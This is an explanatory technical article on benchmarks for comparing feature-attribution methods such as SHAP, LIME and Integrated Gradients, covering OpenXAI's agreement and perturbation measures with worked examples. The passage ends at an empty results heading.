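# OpenXAI and other benchmarks for comparing explanation methods: what they measure and how far their rankings transfer across data types

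## Feature attributions and what a benchmark of them does

Feature attribution explains an individual prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. The features might be income, debts and age in a model that scores loan applications, while in an image classifier they are usually pixels. Explanation methods, such as LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compute these numbers for a model that has already been trained. Practitioners use them in medicine, finance and law, where people may have to account for what a model predicted.

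Different methods often give different feature attributions for the same prediction, and for most real models nobody knows which is correct. Benchmarks of explanation methods address this problem by running several methods on the same models and data, scoring the output and ranking the methods. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) introduced an open-source benchmark of the same name, which ranks six methods on tabular data such as credit records. Its first release covers only tabular data, although its developers consider the methods and measures general enough for other types. Testing is needed to establish whether a ranking made on tabular data also holds for images, text or time series.

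### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the conflict between explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The interviewees said two methods conflicted when they picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the scores differed. All but one said that raw scores from two methods are not directly comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP divides up the predicted probability. Comparisons between methods therefore tend to use ranks and signs.

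The same team then measured the disagreement for six methods on four datasets covering tables, text and images. One was COMPAS, a table with seven features about criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods showed negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second.

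Results for the other data types are harder to interpret. On news articles, most pairs of methods had the same word in fewer than one in ten of the top 11 positions. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The first pair scored patches of neighbouring pixels and the second scored single pixels, so the gap may come from the methods, the unit of explanation, or both.

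Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, that there is no ground-truth attribution to check an explanation against. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a practical side of this problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*: when an attribution looks wrong, the fault may lie with the method or with the model. In their example, Integrated Gradients assigned importance to pixels on the leaf in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly. That could be an error of the method, or the network could be using leaves to recognise butterflies.

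Practitioners have no settled way to resolve disagreements between explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they resolved such conflicts, 86% of the responses were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or that they didn't know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) introduced a way for developers to control the amount of disagreement while training the model. That may be convenient, but two methods that agree can still both misdescribe the model.

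### The methods and their formulas

Here f(x) is the model's output on an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and φᵢ is the score that a method gives to feature i. The output may be a probability or a logit, the raw score that a classifier converts into a probability. Several methods also need a neutral reference input x′, often called the baseline, to represent the absence of the features. Examples include a black image or a row of zeros.

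The simplest method is the gradient:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient attribution for feature i is the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature at the given input. Researchers working with images often take the absolute value and display it as a "saliency map", but OpenXAI keeps the sign.

Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Sundararajan and colleagues note that analysts inspect the product of each coefficient and its feature value in linear models. Feature attribution extends this practice to neural networks.

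SmoothGrad averages the gradient over M copies of the input, each with its own random noise εₘ:

φᵢ = (1/M) Σₘ ∂f(x + εₘ)/∂xᵢ

The averaging evens out slopes that fluctuate sharply from one point to the next. OpenXAI uses 500 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

Integrated Gradients collects the slopes along a straight line from the reference input to the actual input, and multiplies their average by the distance that the feature has moved:

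φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to fix a flaw in the plain gradient. For example, a one-feature model's output might rise from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the feature no importance. Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline of 0, gives it a score of 1. In general, the method's scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input x and the baseline x′. This property is called completeness. OpenXAI, however, runs the method with a setting that omits the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so each score is an average slope and completeness no longer holds.

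Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates the model near the input with a simple linear model g. It draws samples z around x, weights each by its closeness π(z) to x, and chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated models. The score φᵢ is the coefficient of feature i in g. In the original version the samples switch words or image patches on and off. OpenXAI adds small Gaussian noise to the numbers in the table instead, and this turns out to change what the coefficients mean.

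SHAP comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, by Lundberg and Lee. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S keep their values and all others take reference values. With s for the number of features in S,

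φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that lack feature i. The score is the average change in the output when feature i joins the others, over every order in which the features could join. The exact calculation takes 2ⁿ evaluations of v, so OpenXAI uses KernelSHAP, which estimates the values from a sample with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

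SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions even with the same reference input. If a model outputs the smaller of two features, then for the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

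Class activation mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM are outside OpenXAI's list but common in work on images. Both apply to convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer holds a set of feature maps: grids Aₖ that record how strongly pattern k appears at each position p. CAM requires a network that averages each map over its Z positions and then adds up the averages with weights wₖ for the class in question. The importance of a position is

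M(p) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p)

so a position scores highly when it contains patterns that count towards the class. Grad-CAM drops the requirement on the architecture by taking its weights from gradients:

M(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p)), with αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only positions that count as evidence for the class. In the kind of network CAM requires, the gradient ∂f/∂Aₖ(p) equals wₖ/Z everywhere, so the two maps differ only by a constant factor wherever CAM's is positive. Each map has the resolution of the layer it comes from, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. The values in either map do not add up to the prediction.

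### A model with three features

A model small enough to check by hand makes the differences concrete. Let the logit be

z = 2a + b − 0.5c

and let the input be (a, b, c) = (0.1, 3, 2), with zero as the reference value for every feature. Then z = 0.2 + 3 − 1 = 2.2, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this into a probability of 0.90. The table gives each method's scores for the logit. The order goes by size and ignores the sign, which is also how Krishna and colleagues select top features.

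| Method | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | a, b, c |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | a, b, c |
| LIME with numerical noise, no penalty | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | a, b, c |
| Integrated Gradients, OpenXAI's setting | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | a, b, c |
| Gradient times input | 0.2 | 3 | −1 | b, c, a |
| Integrated Gradients, original formula | 0.2 | 3 | −1 | b, c, a |
| SHAP | 0.2 | 3 | −1 | b, c, a |

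The seven procedures give only two answers. The logit is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere, and any method that averages slopes or fits a line to nearby points recovers the coefficients. The other methods multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients can give either answer, depending on one software setting. LIME would also give the second answer, with coefficients of 0.2, 3 and −1, if its samples switched whole features between their present value and zero, as in the original design.

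Explaining the probability instead of the logit changes the numbers but not the two feature rankings. The gradient becomes 0.18, 0.09 and −0.045. SHAP gives 0.03, 0.52 and −0.15, and the original Integrated Gradients gives 0.04, 0.55 and −0.18. Before rounding, the SHAP and Integrated Gradients values each sum to 0.40, which is the predicted probability of 0.90 minus the model's output of 0.50 when every feature is zero.

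### Sensitivity and contribution

Both orders are correct because the two methods measure different things. The gradient measures sensitivity, and a small increase in a moves the output twice as much as the same increase in b. Gradient times input measures contribution. Feature a has the larger coefficient, but its present value is only 0.1, so it adds 0.2 to the logit, while b adds 3. An applicant who wants to know which change would alter a score most needs the gradient, while one who wants to know where the present score came from needs gradient times input.

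Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested how well each kind of method works for each kind of question. They generated data from known equations, trained neural networks on them and compared the attributions with the true effect of each feature. For continuous features, the correlations between gradient or SmoothGrad scores and the true contributions were scattered around zero. The correlations were strong for SHAP-like methods and for Integrated Gradients with the feature means as reference. The gradient was much better at identifying which features mattered. When only half of 20 features had an effect, it separated them almost perfectly from the rest if the effects were linear. The simulations had no correlated features and no interactions, so the results may well be less clear on real data.

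Koenen and Wright trace most of the remaining disagreement to the reference input. In the three-feature model, if the reference value for b were 3 instead of 0, perhaps because 3 is typical, b's contribution would fall from 3 to 0, even though the model and the prediction would be the same. Its gradient would still be 1. Sarpong and Commey state the general principle that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their reference input and other such choices.

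In any ranking, a method may come first because it computes what the measure is built around. A measure built around sensitivity, for example, will tend to favour methods that compute sensitivity.

### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark of explanation methods needs data, trained models, methods to compare, measures, a random control and a rule for ranking. The models matter as well as the data because an attribution describes what a model does, and two models can reach the same accuracy on the same table in different ways. Each measure scores an attribution for some quality, such as faithfulness to the model or stability when the input changes slightly. The ranking rule combines scores from many predictions, and perhaps from several datasets and measures, into one ranking of the methods.

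As a control, OpenXAI includes a method that assigns importance values at random. Other methods' scores are hard to interpret without this baseline. Suppose a measure is the fraction of positions where two orderings have the same feature. Two random orderings match in one position on average, whatever their length. That is 14% of positions for the seven features of COMPAS and 5% for a table with 20 features, so a score of 0.14 is no better than chance on COMPAS but clearly better than chance on the 20-feature table.

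To compare two orderings as a whole, OpenXAI and Krishna and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. For n items without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. The value is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and random orders average 0. In the three-feature model, the gradient ranks a, b and c as 1, 2 and 3, and gradient times input ranks them as 3, 1 and 2. The differences are −2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6, and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

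The correlation depends on how signs are treated. Ranking the contributions 0.2, 3 and −1 from most positive to most negative gives the order b, a, c and changes the correlation with the gradient's order to +0.5. The coefficient is also coarse for short lists. With three items and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

The same formula can compare two rankings of explanation methods. If two datasets rank six methods identically except that the top two change places, ρ is 0.94. A high ρ therefore means that the rankings are similar overall, but the top-ranked method can still differ.

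### Metric transfer and ranking transfer

A benchmark result can transfer in two senses. Metric transfer means a measure still separates good attributions from random ones on a new type of data. Ranking transfer means the methods keep their order when the dataset, the model architecture or the data type changes.

Before comparing a measure's rankings across data types, we need to check that it distinguishes the methods from random attributions, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a measure on which higher is better gives method A 0.12 on tables, method B 0.08 and random attributions 0.04. On time series the three scores are 0.051, 0.050 and 0.050, each uncertain by about 0.002. Method A is still first, but the measure no longer distinguishes either method from random attributions, and repeating the experiment could easily reverse the order of A and B. A reversed order would be equally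 uninformative. Even an order that repeats reliably can fail to show which method explains the model better, for instance when the measure gives higher scores to attributions concentrated on a few features, whether or not the model uses those features.

A metric can transfer to a new data type even when the ranking of methods does not. Had the scores on time series been 0.08 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.04 for random attributions, the metric would have passed its test, but the ranking would not have transferred. *Does Explainability Transfer?* by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran into problems with both rankings and metrics when comparing 13 methods on eight image architectures. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers, and one common measure of faithfulness barely distinguished the methods. A change of order on that measure is therefore weak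 evidence about the methods.

Beating random attributions is also a weak test. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method ranked first on one faithfulness measure often ranked last on another, so a ranking that transfers on one measure may not transfer on another.

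## Agreement with an explanation assumed to be correct

The most direct way to score an attribution is to compare it with the correct explanation. OpenXAI does this for logistic regression, whose logit is a weighted sum of the features, with weights (coefficients) that can be read from the trained model. Agarwal and colleagues treat these coefficients as the correct explanation of every prediction and call a method's agreement with them ground-truth faithfulness.

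### The six agreement measures

OpenXAI takes its six measures from Krishna and colleagues, who designed them to compare two explanation methods with each other. In OpenXAI, the coefficients take the place of one of the methods. Four of the measures look at the K features with the largest scores, ignoring sign:

- Feature agreement is the fraction of the top K features that the two explanations share.
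- Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if its score has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement counts a shared feature only if both the position and the sign match.

Each measure divides its count by K. If T(e) is the set of top K features in the explanation e, and e* is the explanation assumed to be correct,

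feature agreement = |T(e) ∩ T(e*)| / K

The remaining two measures compare longer lists of features. Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, and rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings. Krishna and colleagues apply both measures to the features that interest the user, while OpenXAI applies them to all features.

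The three-feature model from the previous section shows how the measures behave. Its coefficients, which serve as the truth, rank the features a, b, c. Gradient times input gives the same signs but ranks the features b, c, a.

| Measure | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign agreement | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
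| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At K = 1 the two explanations have different top features, and at K = 2 they share only b. At K = 3 both lists contain every feature, so any method would score 1 on feature agreement. No feature has the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is zero at every K. Only one of the three pairs, b and c, is in the same order in both lists, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.33. The rank correlation is −0.5, as calculated earlier.

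To avoid choosing a single K, Agarwal and colleagues average each of the four top-K measures over the test data at every possible K, plot the averages against K, and report the area under the curve. When the area is scaled so that a perfect method scores 1, feature agreement in this example has an area of 0.5, the same as the mean in the table.

### Results for logistic regression

HELOC is a dataset of 9,871 homeowners who applied for a line of credit secured on their homes. It has 23 features, and the model predicts whether the applicant will repay. Agarwal and colleagues report these scores for a logistic regression, averaged over 1,000 test applicants:

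| Method | Feature | Rank | Sign | Signed rank | Pairwise | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.603 | 0.291 |
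| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.599 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.024 | 0.500 | 0.002 |

These averages appear to cover only the top quarter of the features, where agreement is harder to reach by chance, rather than every K. A random ordering of n features shares, on average, a fraction K/n of its top K with the true ordering. Over all values of K from 1 to 23, random attributions should therefore score about 0.52 on feature agreement, but the reported score is 0.149. Averaging only up to K = 6, a quarter of the features rounded up, gives 0.152. The same rule reproduces the random scores on six of the other seven datasets to within 0.006.

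The perfect scores follow from algebra. If p is the predicted probability and wᵢ the coefficient of feature i, then

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · wᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradient always has the same signs and order as the coefficients. SmoothGrad's averaging changes the common factor but not the order.

Integrated Gradients reaches perfect agreement only because of the OpenXAI setting described earlier, which the paper's appendix lists as "multiply_by_inputs: False". With this setting, each score is an average slope, which here is the coefficient times a positive number. With the original formula and a reference of zero, each score would be proportional to xᵢwᵢ, as in gradient times input, and the rank correlation on HELOC would be 0.291 instead of 1.000.

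LIME also estimates the coefficients, but from 1,000 random samples around the input. Its errors are probably sampling errors, which can easily swap the ranks of two features with similar coefficients. On OpenXAI's synthetic dataset, LIME's rank correlation is 0.973 but its rank agreement is only 0.433. These scores measure LIME's accuracy, because the method is meant to estimate the same coefficients that serve as the correct explanation.

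For gradient times input, the sign measures provide no information beyond feature agreement, because OpenXAI rescales each feature to between 0 and 1, and multiplying a coefficient by a positive number cannot change its sign.

The same three gradient-based methods come first on all eight datasets, with scores of 1 except for tiny departures on one dataset. LIME comes next, followed by SHAP and gradient times input. The algebra guarantees the top three places for any logistic regression, whatever the data, so their consistency is not evidence that the ranking as a whole transfers between datasets.

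The contribution methods fall further behind on some datasets than on others. The rank correlation of gradient times input is 0.895 on the synthetic dataset, 0.320 on COMPAS and −0.047 on a diabetes dataset. The correlation is probably highest on the synthetic dataset because its features all have similar distributions, so multiplying by their values changes the order of the coefficients less.

Methods that measure each feature's contribution sometimes score below random attributions. On HELOC, SHAP and gradient times input both have a rank agreement of 0.029, against 0.046 for random attributions. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting financial distress, SHAP has a feature agreement of 0.140 and gradient times input 0.124, against 0.197 for random attributions. Yet in these models, gradient times input gives exactly what each feature adds to the logit relative to a reference of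 zero, up to a common factor if the output is a probability. A score below random therefore does not show that an attribution is unrelated to the model.

### Coefficients or contributions

All six measures give the same number if the explanation being tested and the one assumed to be correct are swapped. If OpenXAI had chosen coefficient times feature value as the correct explanation, gradient times input would score 1.000 on HELOC, and the plain gradient would get the rank correlation of 0.291 that gradient times input has now. The ranking of these two methods depends entirely on that choice.

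Choosing the coefficients has three advantages. They are part of the trained model, so their correctness doesn't depend on assumptions about the data. They also need no reference value, unlike a feature's contribution, which differs depending on whether it is measured from zero or from the average applicant. And because OpenXAI rescales the features, each coefficient is easy to interpret as the change in the logit when the feature goes from the bottom to the top of its range.

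OpenXAI evaluates explanations of individual predictions, but the coefficients it treats as the correct explanation are the same for every applicant. A program that ignored the applicant and always returned those coefficients would get a perfect score.

Koenen and Wright argue that the ideal attribution for a linear model is proportional to the coefficient times the feature value. They object in particular to using gradients as the ground truth for methods that try to divide the output among the features.

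Using contributions as the ground truth would still leave a problem, because the agreement metrics rank features within a single prediction. Koenen and Wright point out that an important feature can score near zero because its value is close to the reference value. In their view, the size of the scores for one prediction cannot show that one feature is more important than another in general.

OpenXAI's ground-truth results are best read as a test of whether a method recovers sensitivity in a linear model. They reveal LIME's estimation errors, but they are not evidence that SHAP is less faithful than the gradient.

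### Models that learn the wrong features

A neural network has no single list of coefficients to use as the correct explanation, so researchers can instead generate artificial data from a known rule, train the network on it, and treat the rule as the correct explanation. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) challenged this practice for graph neural networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The rule describes how the labels were generated, but the network may have learned another way to predict them.

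Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the objection with four features. The labels depend only on A and B, but A is correlated with C, and B with D, so a network can be accurate while relying on C and D. An attribution that correctly ranks C and D highest would then score 0 on feature agreement at K = 2, while one that wrongly ranks A and B highest would score 1. The problem gets worse when the labels follow a more complicated rule.

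Agarwal and colleagues designed a data generator, SynthGauss, to rule this out. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. It places the centres of ten clusters in a space of 20 features. The centre of cluster k has the value 6 on feature k and 0 on all the others, so the clusters lie far apart.
2. It draws points around each centre from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 for every feature and no correlation between features.
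3. For each cluster it draws a mask, a list of zeros and ones that selects the relevant features. Each feature has a 25% chance of selection, so about five matter in a typical cluster.
4. For each cluster it draws a weight between −1 and 1 for every feature.
5. It multiplies each point's feature values by the masked weights of its cluster, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability with the logistic function. Points above the median probability get one label and the rest get the other.

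Suppose the mask for cluster 3 selects only features 2 and 7, with weights of 0.8 and −0.3. The labels in that cluster then depend on 0.8x₂ − 0.3x₇, and the intended explanation for every point there ranks feature 2 first and feature 7 second.

Agarwal and colleagues support the design with Theorem 1. It states that if the features are independent, the clusters are well separated, and each cluster has a unique correct explanation, then the most accurate model trained on the data will adhere to the correct explanation in every cluster. The proof is by contradiction. If the most accurate model relied on other features, or on the right features in the wrong order, one could build a more accurate model that used the right features in the right order.

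Even if the theorem is true, it does not cover the models in the benchmark. Almost perfect accuracy is possible on the synthetic data because the clusters hardly overlap and the labels follow a fixed rule, but OpenXAI's neural network reaches only 90.32% and its logistic regression 81.76%. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) also argue in *XAI-Units*, a paper on a rival benchmark, that the intended explanations are not guaranteed to fit the imperfect models that training produces.

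The proof also includes no justification for its claim that the corrected model would be more accurate. For example, a model could use the right features to choose between the two labels but, when it chooses the positive label, output a probability of 0.9 if some irrelevant feature is high and 0.7 if that feature is low. Its labels could all be correct, in which case no other model could be more accurate. A faithful attribution would still have to give the irrelevant feature some importance, because the model's probabilities depend on it.

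The independence assumption also doesn't quite hold for SynthGauss. Features are independent within a cluster but not across the whole dataset. For example, if feature 1 is near 6, the point almost certainly belongs to cluster 1, so feature 2 is probably near 0. A model needs this information to tell which cluster's rule applies, so it may rely on a feature that the mask for that cluster leaves out.

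The published results do not use the cluster explanations. On the synthetic data, the gradient of the logistic regression scores 1.000 on all six measures. One list of coefficients could not match ten clusters with different weights, so the ground truth in that table must be the regression's own coefficients. For neural networks, Agarwal and colleagues report no agreement scores. They assess faithfulness with PGI and PGU, which perturb the features and need no correct explanation. SynthGauss offers a possible ground truth for neural networks, but OpenXAI's published rankings do not use it as one.

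### Computing the truth from the trained model

Another way to meet the objection is to generate the data artificially but calculate the correct explanation from the trained model. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) did this in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, which introduced the XAI-Bench benchmark. XAI-Bench uses the exact Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, as the correct explanation. The score is the Pearson correlation between a method's attributions and the Shapley values, so it depends on the sizes and signs of the attributions as well as their order.

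Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's average output when only some of the features are known. This average is hard to estimate for real data because few or no records may match the known values. Liu and colleagues generate features from known distributions, such as a multivariate normal distribution with adjustable correlations, so they can calculate the average. The amount of computation doubles with each additional feature, which limits the measure to tables with few features.

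This ground truth favours contribution methods. In the three-feature model, if the features are independent with a mean of zero, the Shapley values for the logit are 0.2, 3 and −1. SHAP would score 1 if it estimated them without error, and the gradient would score 0.40. OpenXAI's measures rank the gradient above SHAP.

When features are correlated, there is still a choice about how to fill in missing ones. Liu and colleagues distinguish explanations that are "true to the model", which fill in missing features without regard to the known ones, from explanations that are "true to the data", which use values that are likely given the known ones.

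A model with the output 2a shows the difference. Let a second feature c have no effect on the model but a correlation of 0.8 with a, let both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let both equal 1 for the case in question. An explanation true to the model gives a the full score of 2 and c nothing. For an explanation true to the data, knowing c alone already suggests that a is about 0.8, and hence an output of 1.6. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can join, the scores are

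φ(a) = (2 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2

φ(c) = (1.6 + 0)/2 = 0.8

The model does not use feature c, yet c gets 40% of the credit. XAI-Bench can compute both the version true to the model and the version true to the data. Liu and colleagues recommend the first for explaining why a model denied someone a loan, and the second for finding the causes of a drug response in genetic data.

Agarwal and colleagues object that models trained on XAI-Bench's data may not follow the intended explanations. This objection is weak against Shapley values that are true to the model, because they are calculated by running the trained model. If the model has learned to use features C and D instead of A and B, the ground-truth values change too. The objection is stronger against values true to the data, which can credit features the model ignores. Using either kind as ground truth still assumes that a good attribution is a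 Shapley value.

### Building the model by hand

For most of their tests on tabular data, Lee and colleagues set the weights of a small neural network by hand instead of training it, so its mechanism is known and its accuracy is perfect. Their benchmark, XAI-Units, pairs each network with an artificial dataset, and each pair tests one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. In their comparison of existing toolkits, they list OpenXAI as having no ground truth available.

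Several of the tests expose errors that the choice between coefficients and contributions cannot explain. In one, a feature matters precisely when its value is zero. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of zero, which is decisive for a medical prediction. Gradient times input always gives that feature a score of zero because it multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. In another test, a categorical feature cancels the effect of a continuous one, as when a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug.

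A third test contains features that add the same amount to the logit of every class. They cannot affect the predicted probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. An explanation of a class's probability should therefore give these features no importance, although an explanation of its logit would correctly give them some. The test is suitable only if the user wants the probability explained.

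The tests can also reveal faults in software, such as a discrepancy Lee and colleagues found in how a popular attribution library implements a method. But this control makes the tests less realistic. A method that handles one handmade mechanism correctly may still fail on a large trained network that combines many of them, and Lee and colleagues do not present the tests as a substitute for real data. For images, XAI-Units uses a weaker standard, the share of the attribution that falls on the foreground object. If a trained network relies on the background, a faithful attribution will score badly, which is the problem Faber and colleagues identified.

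### A benchmark with contributions as the truth

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tested five methods on artificial tables with 20 features and three classes. In the linear task, only five features determine the label. The correct score for each of these is its weight times the distance of its value from the mean, ignoring the sign. This is close to the opposite of OpenXAI's convention, so one might expect SHAP to overtake LIME.

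That did not happen. The average rank correlation with the truth was 0.696 for LIME, 0.642 for SHAP and 0.559 for Integrated Gradients with the original formula. The measure may explain this. The 15 irrelevant features all have a true score of zero and therefore tie. An attribution that puts the five informative features first, in the right order, and gives the others small unequal scores has a correlation of 0.76 with the truth. Reversing the order of the five lowers it only to 0.72, still higher than any method achieved. The measure depends almost entirely on separating relevant features from irrelevant ones, which coefficients can do just as well as contributions.

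The other two tasks use nonlinear rules, one of which includes products of features, as in x₀x₁ + x₂. Katakam derives the correct explanation from the slopes of these rules, not from the trained network, so the comparison would be unfair if the network had learned something else. To reduce this risk, the evaluation leaves out cases that the network misclassified. But a correct prediction does not prove that the network used the intended features. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data despite random noise in the labels, so it must have learned some patterns that are not part of the rule.

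Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, had the highest rank correlation on all three tasks. It multiplies each feature's distance from the mean by a gradient, after filtering out directions in which the network's output rarely changes. The explanation assumed to be correct is also a slope times a distance from the mean, so the benchmark's design may favour this method.

The ranking of the established methods changed between tasks. LIME was ahead of SHAP on the linear task but came last of the five on both nonlinear tasks, with rank correlations of 0.358 and 0.230 against SHAP's 0.511 and 0.466. All three tasks used the same number of features, network architecture and measure, so changing the rule behind the labels was enough to reverse their order.

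## Change in the prediction when features are perturbed

Researchers can test an attribution without knowing the correct explanation, by changing the features it ranks highest and running the model again. OpenXAI calls the result predictive faithfulness and measures it with the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU).

### How PGI and PGU work

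For each prediction, Agarwal and colleagues compute PGI in four steps:

1. Rank the features by importance according to the attribution.
2. Add a small amount of random noise to the top K features and leave the others unchanged.
3. Run the model on the altered input and record how far the predicted probability has moved, in either direction. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies and take the average.
4. Repeat for other values of K and take the area under the curve of the averages.

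PGU works in the same way, except that the noise goes on the features outside the top K. If x′ is the input with noise on the top K features, x″ is the input with noise on the others, and E stands for the average over noisy copies,

PGI(K) = E |f(x) − f(x′)|

PGU(K) = E |f(x) − f(x″)|

A good attribution has a high PGI and a low PGU. The noise on continuous features follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, a tenth of the feature's range after rescaling. Discrete features flip with a probability of about 8%, which gives the same average size of change.

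Both measures use only the order of the features, so an attribution of 2, 1 and −0.5 gets the same result as one of 100, 1 and −0.001. The formulas take the absolute difference, so a feature that lowers the probability counts as much as one that raises it.

The three-feature model from the earlier sections has the logit z = 2a + b − 0.5c, the input (0.1, 3, 2) and a predicted probability of 0.90. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a changes the probability by about 0.014 on average, compared with 0.007 for b and 0.004 for c. Noise on two features partly cancels out, so adding it to both a and b changes the probability by about 0.016, less than the sum of 0.021. The table compares the gradient, which ranks the features a, b, c, with gradient times input, which ranks them b, c, a.

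| Measure and method | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGI, gradient | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| PGI, gradient times input | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| PGU, gradient | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.004 |
| PGU, gradient times input | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.010 |

The gradient wins on both measures, and it would do so for any logistic regression with continuous features. Noise on a set of features S changes the logit by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of

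0.1 · √(Σ wᵢ²)

where the sum runs over the features in S. The larger this number, the further the probability moves on average. PGI is therefore highest at every K when the top K features are those with the largest coefficients, ignoring sign. The agreement measures reward the same order, so for these models they and PGI are not independent evidence.

### Deletion and insertion

PGI and PGU derive from deletion and insertion, two measures for images that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE*. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. If the attribution is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good attribution gives a large area.

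Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement. A person asked to mark the evidence for "car" in a photograph would outline the car, but the model may have relied on the road.

The deletion and insertion measures replace pixels with different values. Deletion sets pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Insertion avoids a constant background, because the restored pixels can form misleading shapes. For example, the classifier may label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon.

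Unlike PGI, deletion replaces features outright, and its score improves only when the probability falls. The first difference is enough to change which method scores best. In the three-feature model, replacing a with zero changes the probability by 0.019, replacing b changes it by 0.590, and replacing c by 0.061. The order is now b, c, a, the same as for gradient times input.

The second difference affects c, which has a negative contribution. Replacing c with zero raises the probability, so the best deletion order leaves it until last. Deleting b, then a, then c changes the probability from 0.90 to 0.31, then 0.27, then 0.50, an average of 0.36 after deletion. The gradient's order gives 0.88, 0.27 and 0.50, an average of 0.55.

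Deletion and insertion can also favour different methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. It recommends deletion over insertion. Deletion starts from the original image, while insertion started from a black image in the paper's experiments.

### OpenXAI's results

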